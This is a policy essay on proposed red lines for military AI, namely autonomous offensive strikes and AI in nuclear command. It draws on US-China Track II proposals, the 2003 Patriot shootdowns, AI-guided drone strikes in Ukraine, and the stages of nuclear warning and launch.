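# Red lines for military AI: autonomous offensive strike and nuclear command as a common baseline for rival states

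## The two proposed red lines and what they would forbid

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sift intelligence, plan operations, steer drones and, in some weapons, choose targets. Most proposals for governing these uses set conditions such as testing, training and legal review. Others set red lines, which are uses of AI that states would agree to rule out in all circumstances. Two red lines recur in these proposals. One would forbid launching an offensive strike without a human decision. The other would forbid giving AI control of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, people, procedures and links through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and sends the order to its forces.

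The proposals come from UN officials, arms control groups and scholars in the United States and China. The South China Morning Post reported in July 2026 that Robin Geiss, head of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, had argued that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic for now. Geiss added that countries broadly agreed on keeping human control over the use of force and AI out of nuclear command. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, called for a formal commitment to human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

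The most detailed proposals addressed to Washington and Beijing come from a Track II dialogue, meaning unofficial expert talks, often meant to prepare for official ones. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing have convened it since October 2019. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits the dialogue with laying the groundwork for the Lima statement, in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings is not a neutral judge of its own influence, but the participants' proposals are at least close to what the two governments have been willing to discuss.

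### Offensive strikes and the human in the loop

Writers on military AI classify weapons by a person's role in the "loop" of finding a target, deciding to attack it and firing. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. For example, a crew at a ground station identifies the target for an American MQ-9 Reaper drone and releases the missile. With a human on the loop, the machine can attack unprompted while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx gun, which many warships carry, works this way in automatic mode. Its radar detects an incoming missile, its software calculates whether the missile threatens the ship, and the gun opens fire. A sailor has no time to approve each burst but can order the gun to hold fire. With a human out of the loop, nobody is involved once the system is active. Israel's Harpy, which China bought in the 1990s, flies to an area, circles there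 and dives on an enemy radar when it detects one transmitting.

These positions describe how a system is operated as much as what kind of machine it is. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites the legal scholar Brian Cox on a system that can run in any of the three modes, "depending on the preference of the operator". A ban on specific hardware would therefore miss much of what it was meant to prevent.

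A ban on all autonomous weapons would also cover defensive systems that hardly anyone in this debate wants to ban. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it includes supervised systems. A Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, meets that definition in automatic mode. The proposed red line therefore covers only offensive strikes, meaning attacks on an adversary's forces or territory, as opposed to shooting down an incoming weapon. A ship's gun could still destroy a missile a few seconds from impact. A battery that automatically fired back at the launcher would be forbidden, even though the other side shot first, because its shells would land on the adversary's forces.

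The distinction between offense and defense works well for guns and missiles but less well for software. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, a participant in the dialogue, has described a case where one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious network activity and the other country mistakes the response for an attack. Defenders who disable the server an intrusion came from are acting in someone else's territory, and both sides may be unsure whether that counts as a strike.

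A harder question is which decision a person has to make. Someone chooses when and where to launch a Harpy, which then finds its own targets. That choice is enough if the red line only requires a person to decide to begin a strike. But if a person must approve each attack, any offensive use of the Harpy breaches the red line.

Members of the Track II dialogue differ on how much human control to require. In a joint publication of the two delegations, Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, proposed mutual pledges requiring "affirmative human authorization for any weapons employment" when American and Chinese forces meet in peacetime, for instance when fighters intercept a patrol aircraft. This would require a human in the loop and, on its face, cover defensive as well as offensive fire, but it would lapse once the two countries were at war. Sun Chenghao of the Tsinghua centre would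 accept a human either in or on the loop for identifying targets in lethal operations, and did not limit the rule to peacetime. Under Sun's version, a drone could attack a ship without prior human approval as long as someone was watching and could call it off.

### What "AI control" of nuclear command can mean

In NC3, satellites and radars watch for launches, and computers and staff turn their signals into a warning. The leader confers with advisers and decides, and communication links carry an authenticated order to missile crews, submarines and bombers. Guerra (2025) describes NC3 as sensors, communication links and decision-making frameworks that serve both conventional and nuclear operations. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, distinguishes NC3 from nuclear command and control in the narrow sense, which is the authority a president exercises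 over the weapons.

"AI control" of such a system could mean at least three things. The AI could decide on nuclear use or send the order itself. It could provide decision support, sorting the evidence or proposing a response while a person formally decides. Or it could run the warning and communication links, judging whether a sensor reading is a missile or routing messages between headquarters and the forces, without recommending any action.

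Nearly every proposal would ban AI from launching nuclear weapons. This is also the easiest ban for governments to accept, since they can honour it while installing AI everywhere else in the command system, and several specialists doubt that it removes the main danger. Qi Haotian of Peking University, writing in Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, argues that the problem goes beyond "controlling the button" because AI is used at many points in a large human-machine system. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini make the same case about decision-support software. They argue that it leaves a human formally in charge, but that time pressure and opaque outputs can reduce the influence of that person's judgement, and nuclear early warning is one of their two scenarios. Saltini and Pan argue in *When the world's at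 stake*, published by War on the Rocks, that errors can spread undetected through a complex system whether or not a human remains in the decision-making loop.

A ban on all three kinds would meet these objections, and Geiss's phrase about keeping nuclear command "strictly outside the ambit of AI" amounts to one if taken literally. Sun calls a complete ban on AI in NC3 "unrealistic" and thinks both countries should also weigh the possible benefits of integration. The alternative is to restrict only some uses of AI in NC3. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su and Chernavskikh, 2025) urges states to go beyond the "human in the loop" formula and set red lines for both the extent and the type of AI in nuclear and related systems. Depending on where states put them, these lines could restrict AI that recommends or AI that runs the links.

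### The Brookings and Tsinghua proposals

The dialogue's published work began further back, with the question of which dangers deserve attention first. Melanie Sisson is a senior fellow at Brookings. Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, the publication to which Kahl and Sun also contributed, described how a crisis might start, either from a technical failure or from a government's decision to use an AI system in a provocative way. Sisson then offered three methods of ranking such causes. The familiar one is risk, defined as

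probability × seriousness,

but nobody has an accepted way to estimate the probability of an AI-powered military crisis. One alternative is to count the foreseeable scenarios in which each category of system could set off a crisis, which leaves out the scenarios nobody foresees. The other is to rank systems by maturity, meaning how close they are to military use, and to revise the ranking as the technology moves. Sisson saw no basis for more confidence in one method than in another.

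This hierarchy of risks contains no prohibitions, and the two red lines would rank high in it for different reasons. A nuclear launch by AI, however improbable, tops any list that ranks risks by seriousness alone, which Sisson allows. Autonomous strike tops a list that ranks them by maturity, since weapons like the Harpy are already in service. A government that insisted on the standard risk formula could keep disputing both as long as the probabilities were unknown.

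The replies to Sisson moved from method to specific proposals. Kahl wanted to supplement the Lima statement with a mutual pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other side's nuclear command, control and communications. Sun called for a "red-line consensus" on categories of military AI that are strictly off limits, and asked that nuclear command and control keep a human in or on the loop. Read strictly, having a human on the loop would let a machine proceed towards launch unless someone stopped it, which is weaker than the Lima statement. But Sun has praised that statement as a clear red line, so Sun probably meant the looser standard for other parts of the system, such as processing sensor data. Sun also warned that in many systems that nominally have a human in or on the loop, that person now gives only formal approval.

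Xiao Qian (2025), deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, also called for red lines in the same collection, but these would protect each state's secrets from its rival rather than forbid any weapon. Xiao wrote that the two countries should define and mutually recognise security red lines around sensitive areas where cooperation is not feasible. Each side would exclude those areas from cooperation, refrain from steadily enlarging them, and cooperate on less sensitive matters. Xiao does cite the Lima statement as a valuable precedent, though as evidence that agreement is possible despite such concerns.

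In September 2026, Brookings published Sisson and Jiang's *Advancing human control of military AI*, which has an American and a Chinese half. Baptista and Chen (2026) reported its main recommendations for Reuters in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Sisson argued that humans should keep sole authority to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) or strategically important infrastructure. A country under such an attack might be unable to tell whether it was ordered or caused by a malfunction. Jiang proposed explicit red lines forbidding AI to decide independently to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems autonomously. Jiang also proposed protections for energy, finance and healthcare. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

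Much of this concerns AI that is outside a state's own nuclear system and aimed at another state's. None of the three meanings of AI control covers that case, so it has its own column in the table.

| Proposal | Kind of AI control it would ban at home | AI used against the other side's NC3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lima statement | AI that launches | Not covered |
| Kahl, in Sisson | AI that launches, by building on Lima | Bans any interference by means of AI |
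| Sun, in Sisson and Xiao and colleagues | AI that launches; further limits left to negotiation | No specific ban |
| Sisson in 2026, as reported by Baptista and Chen | None in the reported proposal | Bans attacks that no human initiated |
| Jiang in 2026, as reported by Baptista and Chen | AI that launches | Bans autonomous attacks |
| Geiss, in the South China Morning Post | All three kinds, if taken literally | Not addressed |

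The rules in the right-hand column differ seriously on attacks that a human orders. Suppose an American officer orders an AI tool to attack a Chinese nuclear communications network. The officer has complied with Sisson's rule, because a human initiated the attack, and arguably with Jiang's, because the AI did not act autonomously. Kahl's pledge forbids the operation outright because it protects the network itself. The 2026 wording protects against accidents, so each side could still attack on purpose.

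The two delegations compile glossaries because of problems like these. The American and Chinese experts each keep their own list, so that each side can see what the other means. Brookings (2024) published the first American version in August 2024, and the experts added nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026. Xiao and colleagues count three terminology reports from each side over 14 rounds of talks. The two sides had no single agreed list in October 2025, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025). The American glossary has entries for autonomous weapons, command and control, and two kinds of escalation, but none for "red line", for NC3 or for the positions in, on and out of the loop. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) found in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that states more widely also lack shared definitions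 of these positions and of human control.

Jiang has asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries cannot use identical words to justify different degrees of autonomy. The American glossary lists three components: operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful; and designers, testers and trainers have done what effective control requires. If this definition applied to nuclear decisions, a rule that seemed to ban only AI that launches weapons would arguably also cover some AI that recommends launching them, because a leader with a few minutes to accept or reject a recommendation that nobody can check may not be making an informed decision. The American experts stress that their definitions are not official, and neither government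 has accepted this one for nuclear use.

### Red lines, principles and a baseline

Both governments already have principles for the responsible use of military AI. Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and certain autonomous weapons must pass a review by senior officials before development and again before fielding. Beijing says that military AI should stay safe, reliable, controllable and under human control. Principles like these govern how a state uses a technology, and each state judges for itself what is "appropriate" or "controllable". A red line, which Sun compares to a taboo, prohibits one use outright, so that no review, emergency or military advantage can justify it. It covers far fewer uses than a principle does, but a breach is easier to identify, provided the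 parties have defined their terms.

Rivals have not consistently found the softer kind of commitment easier to sign. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reported that neither country joined the declaration at the third summit on responsible military AI, in A Coruña, Spain. Their presidents had earlier agreed in Lima on a single sentence about nuclear weapons, which gave each side less to object to than a broad text does.

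A shared baseline builds on that narrowness. It is a minimum set of limits that rival states accept even though they agree on little else, and to which they can add further rules. Kahl's "common baseline of shared AI risks" is more preliminary, an agreed list of dangers with no limits attached. Sun has sketched how states might add to the Lima statement. Britain, France and Russia could adopt the same principle. The United States and China could extend it to other strategic systems with high deterrence value, starting in Track II talks because nobody has settled which systems those are. They could also deepen it by breaking nuclear operations into separate steps of deployment and decision, identifying the risks at each step and looking for red lines that both would accept.

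A shared baseline does not oblige states to agree to further limits. In February 2026, Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cited by Baptista and Chen, wrote that the Lima principle marked important common ground between the United States and China. Saalman also saw signs that each country was building AI further into its nuclear forces and connected systems.

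## How a strike without human approval could start or widen a war

An attack has six steps. Sensors detect an object. People or software identify it, say as a warship, a ferry or a decoy, and select which objects to attack. A person approves the attack, the weapon engages the target, and the attacker assesses what it hit. On the American Patriot, a truck-mounted battery that shoots down aircraft and missiles, a switch determines whether a person must approve a shot. In semi-automatic mode the battery holds fire until an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it (Hawley 2017, *Patriot Wars*).

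Removing approval changes the other five steps as well. The table takes the case of a drone hunting for missile launchers.

| Step | A person approves each attack | Nobody approves each attack |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The operator can ask for a second look or another sensor | The drone has only its own sensors |
| Identification | Staff compare the image with other knowledge, such as civilian traffic in the area | Software matches the image to categories from its training |
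| Selection | A person picks this launcher | Before take-off, a person picked "launchers" and an area |
| Approval | A person can refuse shortly before the strike | The order to launch the drone is the last human decision |
| Engagement | The operator can often still call off the weapon | Nobody can call it off once the radio link is gone |
| Assessment | Video and logs show what the operator saw | There may be no record at all |

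The human decision in the right-hand column comes earlier and is more general. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) that the operators in one Russian drone strike "selected a target category, not a victim". If a bus drives into the area after launch, or two presidents agree on a ceasefire, the drone will still continue its attack. Gerald Mako points out in *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that weapons without a data link may leave few logs or video feeds, which makes it hard to establish who was responsible for an attack. A president may therefore be unable to tell a rival why a ship was attacked.

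### From one strike to a war

The simplest danger is misidentification. Image-recognition software is often brittle: its accuracy falls sharply in conditions unlike those in its training data, even when the difference would seem irrelevant to a person. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. A war between the United States and China would be full of unfamiliar conditions, because the two have never fought each other with their current weapons and each would try to deceive the other's sensors. Software can also identify an object correctly but misinterpret what it is doing. The paper describes an autonomous border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire, which would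 start the kind of battle that warning shots are meant to avoid.

The danger grows when both sides have automated the decision to strike. Suppose a Chinese destroyer's software mistakes an American surveillance drone for an incoming missile and shoots it down. Armed American drones nearby detect the launch and strike the destroyer. Chinese shore batteries, programmed to respond to any hit on a ship, fire at the American fleet. Apart from the first misidentification, every system has worked as designed, and the exchange could be over before either president has time to intervene.

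Mako calls this a "flash crash", after episodes in which trading algorithms react to one another and share prices plunge within minutes. *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (Qi, 2026) raises the same worry in Beijing, that high-speed fighting could escape commanders' control and turn an isolated incident into a confrontation that is hard to contain. *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counts uncrewed autonomous systems among five ways military AI could raise the risk of war between the two countries.

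None of them cites a case of two automated forces escalating like this, so the argument rests largely on the analogy with markets. If anything, the analogy understates the problem, because a stock exchange can halt trading and cancel the worst trades, but nobody has the authority to halt two rival navies. A ban on autonomous offensive strikes would interrupt the escalation after the first shot. The destroyer might still shoot down the drone by mistake, because the ban does not cover missile defence, but the American drones could not attack the destroyer until a person approved.

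Strikes without human approval would also make it harder for rival governments to judge each other's intentions from what their forces do in a crisis. If both know that every strike needs a person's approval, each can treat the other's strikes and restraint as choices made by somebody in the chain of command. If machines can strike without approval, the victim also has to consider whether a malfunction or a badly worded instruction caused the strike. It might retaliate for an accident, or mistake the start of a real attack for one. An attacker could also claim that a deliberate strike was a malfunction, which would make honest explanations less believable. Sisson raised the same concern about cyberattacks on nuclear command.

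Human approval is an imperfect sign that a government intended a strike, since officers sometimes exceed their orders or shoot at the wrong targets. A plausible malfunction also gives two governments that want to avoid war an excuse to stop. But the excuse only works if the victim believes it, and it would become less convincing after the second or third incident.

### A worked example

Large numbers of identical systems add another danger, because every copy of the software has the same flaws. In a hypothetical force of 200 drones and ships, each one classifies 50 contacts (objects its sensors pick up) a day. The software wrongly labels 1 contact in 100,000 as hostile, and attacks whatever it labels hostile.

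200 × 50 = 10,000 contacts a day

10,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.1 mistaken attacks a day

That is one mistaken attack every ten days. If a reviewer must approve each attack and catches 90% of the errors, the rate falls to 0.01 a day, or one every hundred days. Over a month-long crisis, the chance of at least one mistaken attack falls from about 95% to about 26%.

Real wars can have similar proportions. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and that about 60 Patriot batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened the areas the batteries were defending. If the batteries had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, they would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones.

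The figures for the hypothetical force assume that a mistake by one drone does not make a mistake by another more likely. This is a bad assumption if the drones run identical software. Suppose that all the errors have a single cause, such as a new type of radar on fishing boats, and that every drone attacks one boat when that radar appears. The long-run average could still be 0.1 mistaken attacks a day, but all 200 attacks would happen on a single day every five and a half years. A government can apologise for one sunk boat, but 200 attacks in a day would look like the start of a war.

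The error rate of 1 in 100,000 would come from tests, so it would hold only in similar conditions. If jamming or a new kind of camouflage raised the rate to 1 in 100, the same force would make 100 mistaken attacks a day.

The reviewer may also catch far fewer than 90% of the errors. A person who can check a second sensor or telephone another headquarters may well catch most of the software's mistakes. A person who sees only the software's own display has little evidence to check it against, and people tend to trust machines more than they should (automation bias). If that reviewer caught 20% of the errors, there would be a mistaken attack every twelve and a half days, which is hardly better than having no reviewer. But even a mediocre reviewer could help more against a shared flaw than this average suggests. Someone who had to approve 200 attacks on fishing boats in one morning would probably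 become suspicious after the first few and could stop the rest.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Register (2004) quoted a British government report that blamed inexperienced American troops who relied heavily on technology to make decisions, and a failure of the aircraft's "identification friend or foe" system, which answers a coded radio challenge. The Defense Science Board reported that the identification system had already performed poorly in many training exercises.

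Commanders responded by putting the launchers on standby so that a person could check again before anything fired. This safeguard failed, according to Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with the Patriot. Radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18. The two shootdowns killed three airmen, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005).

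The Patriot nominally had a human on the loop. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites the manufacturer's description of automated operations with a human override. In the second shootdown, the battery fired because of a person's order, but that person had not decided to fire. Breaking Defense applied the phrase "illusion of human judgment" to the Patriot for this reason, and quoted Hawley's view that a badly trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice.

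When the Army first fielded the Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews then used that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Hawley argues that the Army came away overconfident and kept relying on automatic mode despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. This history matters for any red line because the guidance restricted how crews used a capability that every battery still had, so one apparent success was enough to undo it.

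The Patriot's record does not justify banning automatic defence. The batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the defended areas, and none of those missiles did any damage. The Defense Science Board thought largely automatic operation would be necessary under heavy missile attack but unsuitable when many friendly aircraft were flying, and it recommended more operator control. People also made this kind of mistake in the same war. The crew of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that they believed was an enemy missile site. All these mistaken attacks happened between allies, who had no reason to retaliate.

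### Autonomous strikes in Ukraine

In Ukraine, drones on both sides already finish some attacks without a pilot, usually because jamming can cut the radio link. A pilot chooses the target, then software locks on and steers the last stretch. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* describes one such drone, the Bumblebee, which can dive onto its target after losing contact with its operator. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* describes a night mission in which three Ukrainian drones flew towards a Russian position and software coordinated the timing of the strike, though a person seems to have chosen where they went.

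In a claim that emerged in June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, said that ten quadcopters killed Russian soldiers without human control in a single test in 2024. They flew to the front near Bakhmut, switched to an AI-controlled "Terminator mode" and attacked whatever they detected in a set area. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

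Castellanos-Jankiewicz treats these deaths as established, but the evidence is thin. Kokhanovskyy makes drones and was speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. According to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, piloted drones later found a couple of dead soldiers, so the claim that the test drones killed them is an inference. Mako notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and that Ukraine officially fields no weapons of this kind.

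The evidence is better for a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reported for the New York Times that a small drone heading for a gas station hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two other people. Ukrainian investigators found that drones used against the city carried cameras but no antennas. A drone flying to fixed coordinates needs no antenna either, so the onboard computers are stronger evidence. Each was a cheap commercial Nvidia module, and the one in the fatal attack was unencrypted. Ukrainian officials said they found terrain images on it for navigation, and code showing which targets the drone was trained to recognise, such as propane tanks.

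Meduza (2026), a Russian news outlet in exile, pointed out that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the New York Times article. Reporters photographed the modules inside two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. The rest of the forensic evidence comes from Ukraine, a party to the war. The software's role was also narrower than Kramer's headline suggests. Russian operators chose the gas station, and the software was supposed to choose the tank. The drone crashed before it reached it, so the deaths are poor evidence of how well such software picks its targets.

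The Russians decided to begin the strike but did not approve the final target, so, as with the Harpy, the attack would have crossed the proposed red line only if the line requires that approval. Neither side in this war seems likely to hold back. Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, said Ukrainian forces were testing their own in Crimea.

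### The legal and moral objections

International humanitarian law, which governs how armies fight, requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians. It also forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage (proportionality). Software can learn to recognise a tank, but judging proportionality is harder because the value of destroying that tank depends on the commander's plan and may change within the hour. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that the law treats each attack as the result of a separate decision, whereas a swarm spreads its decisions over many machines. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict.

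Lawyers disagree about whether existing law provides enough accountability. Some say it does, because commanders answer for whatever weapons they deploy. Castellanos-Jankiewicz replies that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so a court is unlikely to convict a commander whose drone killed people unforeseeably after losing contact. Both could be right, since the commander's duty may be clear but almost impossible to enforce when no record shows what the drone detected. Apart from enforcement, opponents of these weapons think it morally wrong to reduce a person to a data point and kill them without anyone having considered whether they should die.

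These arguments apply to any autonomous weapon, whichever state uses it and against whom, so they are less useful for explaining why rivals in particular should agree on a limit. A drone that sinks a destroyer on the open sea, far from any civilian, could comply with the rules on distinction and proportionality and still start a war.

### The case against a ban

Armies facing heavy jamming have a strong reason to want autonomy. Drone pilots in Ukraine have become prime targets, and a drone that needs constant contact is useless once the enemy cuts the link. Under a strict rule, a state would have to give up attacks that its opponent might keep making.

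The usual answer is to have a person choose the target before the link fails, as Bumblebee operators do, and leave only the steering to the software. This preserves human approval with little loss of military capability when the target is a building or vehicle the pilot can already see. It does not help a drone that must search for mobile launchers far behind the front, where nobody can see the target in advance. Under a strict rule, that drone would have to turn back when it lost contact. Supporters of a ban should admit that this would limit what the military can do.

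Speed is a stronger argument for autonomous defence than for autonomous attack. Despite the criticism of the Patriot's automatic mode, Hawley accepts that intercepting a ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for a person to approve each step. An attacker usually chooses when to begin and can wait a minute for approval. The exceptions are targets that appear only briefly, such as a launcher that fires and drives away. Where the system operates also matters. The logic of the Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley considers that logic unsuitable for the lower sky, where friendly aircraft, missiles and false radar tracks are much easier to confuse.

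Some experts also expect machines to distinguish combatants from civilians better than frightened or exhausted soldiers do, and Kramer reports an argument that armies should one day be required to put AI in their weapons. A drone with a camera can at least check its target before it strikes, whereas an artillery shell hits whatever is there.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes the kind of human error these experts have in mind. Ramos led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was in one place. Ramos authorised fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have prevented the error, but still opposes letting a machine make the decision, arguing that close ground combat requires judgements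 about intent and context that software cannot make.

Software may come to do things it cannot do now, but there is little evidence that it already does better. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined the introduction of AI to American targeting in Somalia and found more harm to civilians and no evidence that the technology had reduced it. People still made the decisions, so this was not a test of autonomous weapons, but it suggests that better software does not automatically mean fewer deaths.

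An army can use accurate targeting software and still keep human approval by requiring the software and a person to agree before a weapon fires, as with the reviewer in the worked example. The army then loses some time and some valid targets. Even if software became more accurate than any soldier, a flaw shared across weapons could still cause hundreds of wrong attacks at once, and a rival still could not tell whether anyone had intended them. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude and on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse a sensor. But American and Chinese forces are most likely to meet there, so a single mistake would do the most diplomatic damage in those places, even if the risk of misidentification may be lowest there.

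### Why the line runs at offensive or "major" strikes

Limiting the ban to offensive strikes exempts missile defence, where the argument that humans are too slow to respond is strongest. The Shenzhen understanding between Presidents Trump and Xi in November 2026 is narrower still. US officials describe it as meaning that no major military operation should be launched without a human involved. Governments give up little by accepting such a limit, since few leaders want a machine to start a large war for them, and their commanders can still use autonomous weapons in smaller actions.

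Both versions have large gaps. Neither would have prevented the Patriot shootdowns, because those were defensive. The word "launched" is also a problem, because a president's order to invade would count as human involvement, and thousands of drones could then pick their own targets without breaking the rule. Both versions also allow software to recommend targets, even if an officer approves them in a hurry.

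The word "major" has the most serious consequences in a crisis between rivals. It covers the 200 simultaneous attacks in the worked example only if somebody counts them as one operation, even though no commander planned them together. It probably does not cover one drone sinking one patrol boat, a mistake the same force would make every ten days.

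## How AI in the nuclear command chain could lead to a mistaken launch

As far as outsiders can tell, no state lets software launch nuclear weapons on its own. A mistaken launch would more likely come from a leader who believed a false warning. The process from first sensor reading to launch has seven stages: sensing, data fusion, assessment, the leader's conference, authentication, transmission of the order, and execution. AI could contribute to a mistake at any of them.

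The American system is the best documented. A missile fired from Russia or China takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. Staff need some of this time to assess the warning and send an order. A president who wants to launch before the missiles land may have less than ten minutes to decide.

### From the sensors to the president

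Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust soon after launch, and ground radars pick up the missile several minutes later. Software already does some of the detection and tracking, while operators interpret the results. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The software estimates whether an object is a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. AI could also compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or detect that a sensor has begun to fail.

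The weakness of such software is its training data. Nobody has recorded a large nuclear attack, so the software has to learn from missile tests, space launches and simulations. Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani, writing in 2025 for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, warn that it could misread space debris or a routine rocket launch as hostile, and that an enemy could tamper with the training data. A filter can also discard a real missile as a false track.

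The next stage, fusion, combines the readings into one picture. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss, according to Agahi. A combined picture may hide disagreement between the sources. An operator who sees missiles on the satellite display and nothing on the radar knows that something is wrong, but would miss the conflict if the system showed only "attack, 87% likely".

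Officers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, then assess how confident they are that the attack is real. AI could give them a probability or an estimate of the enemy's intentions. Agahi thinks AI may be good at detecting launches but poor at judging whether a launch is a threat, because that depends on political and military context. US Strategic Command, which operates the nuclear forces, already uses AI. Its head said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret large streams of data. Kimball quoted the remark in his speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026). It is unclear from the remark which data streams these are and whether any of them are used in nuclear assessments.

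If the warning still looks real, the president joins a conference with advisers and commanders. AI could summarise the evidence for them, propose responses and predict how the enemy would react. No public evidence shows that the United States has prepared to use AI this way. Kimball worries that commanders under pressure would receive a menu of computer-generated options that leaves out more creative ones. For example, a menu compiled from war plans might list four sizes of nuclear strike but not the options of waiting ten minutes or telephoning Moscow.

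### From the order to the launch

A president ordering a launch reads a code from a card to prove their identity. Voice or face recognition could supplement the code, though no public report describes such a plan. Recognition software might reject a hoarse or frightened president, or accept a good imitation. Even perfect authentication would confirm only who gave the order, not whether a false warning prompted it.

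The Pentagon then sends a short coded message to the forces by several routes, including satellites, radio and aircraft. AI could choose routes that avoid damaged links and look for intruders in the network. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) mentions the use of AI in NC3 cybersecurity, the most specific report of AI inside the system. It adds that nuclear operations are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

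At the last stage, missile and submarine crews check the launch order against codes kept in a safe, and at least two people must act together to launch. No public report describes AI doing any of this. The codes and the two-person rule protect against forged orders and rogue officers but do little to prevent a president's mistake, because the crew's job is to carry out any valid order quickly. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

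The public record is thin, and specialists' accounts of it differ. In September 2025 Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) or into formal decisions on nuclear use. A year later the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* described AI as already entering parts of the nuclear enterprise. The accounts differ partly because they draw the boundary in different places, as Shanahan also thought AI was almost certain to enter systems next to NC3. Mennesson and Harjani found no mention of the subject in the published AI policies of either Washington or Beijing.

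### False messages, outages and shared systems

The communication links between these stages can fail even if every sensor and person performs well. An enemy could insert a false message or alter a real one. Codes make a launch order very hard to forge, but much of the information that reaches leaders earlier in a crisis has weaker protection or none. Shanahan warns that adversaries could fabricate leaders' statements with deepfake audio or video, or use language models to write disinformation aimed at the indicators that warning staff monitor. Codes also don't help when a genuine sender transmits false information, which is how the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 spread.

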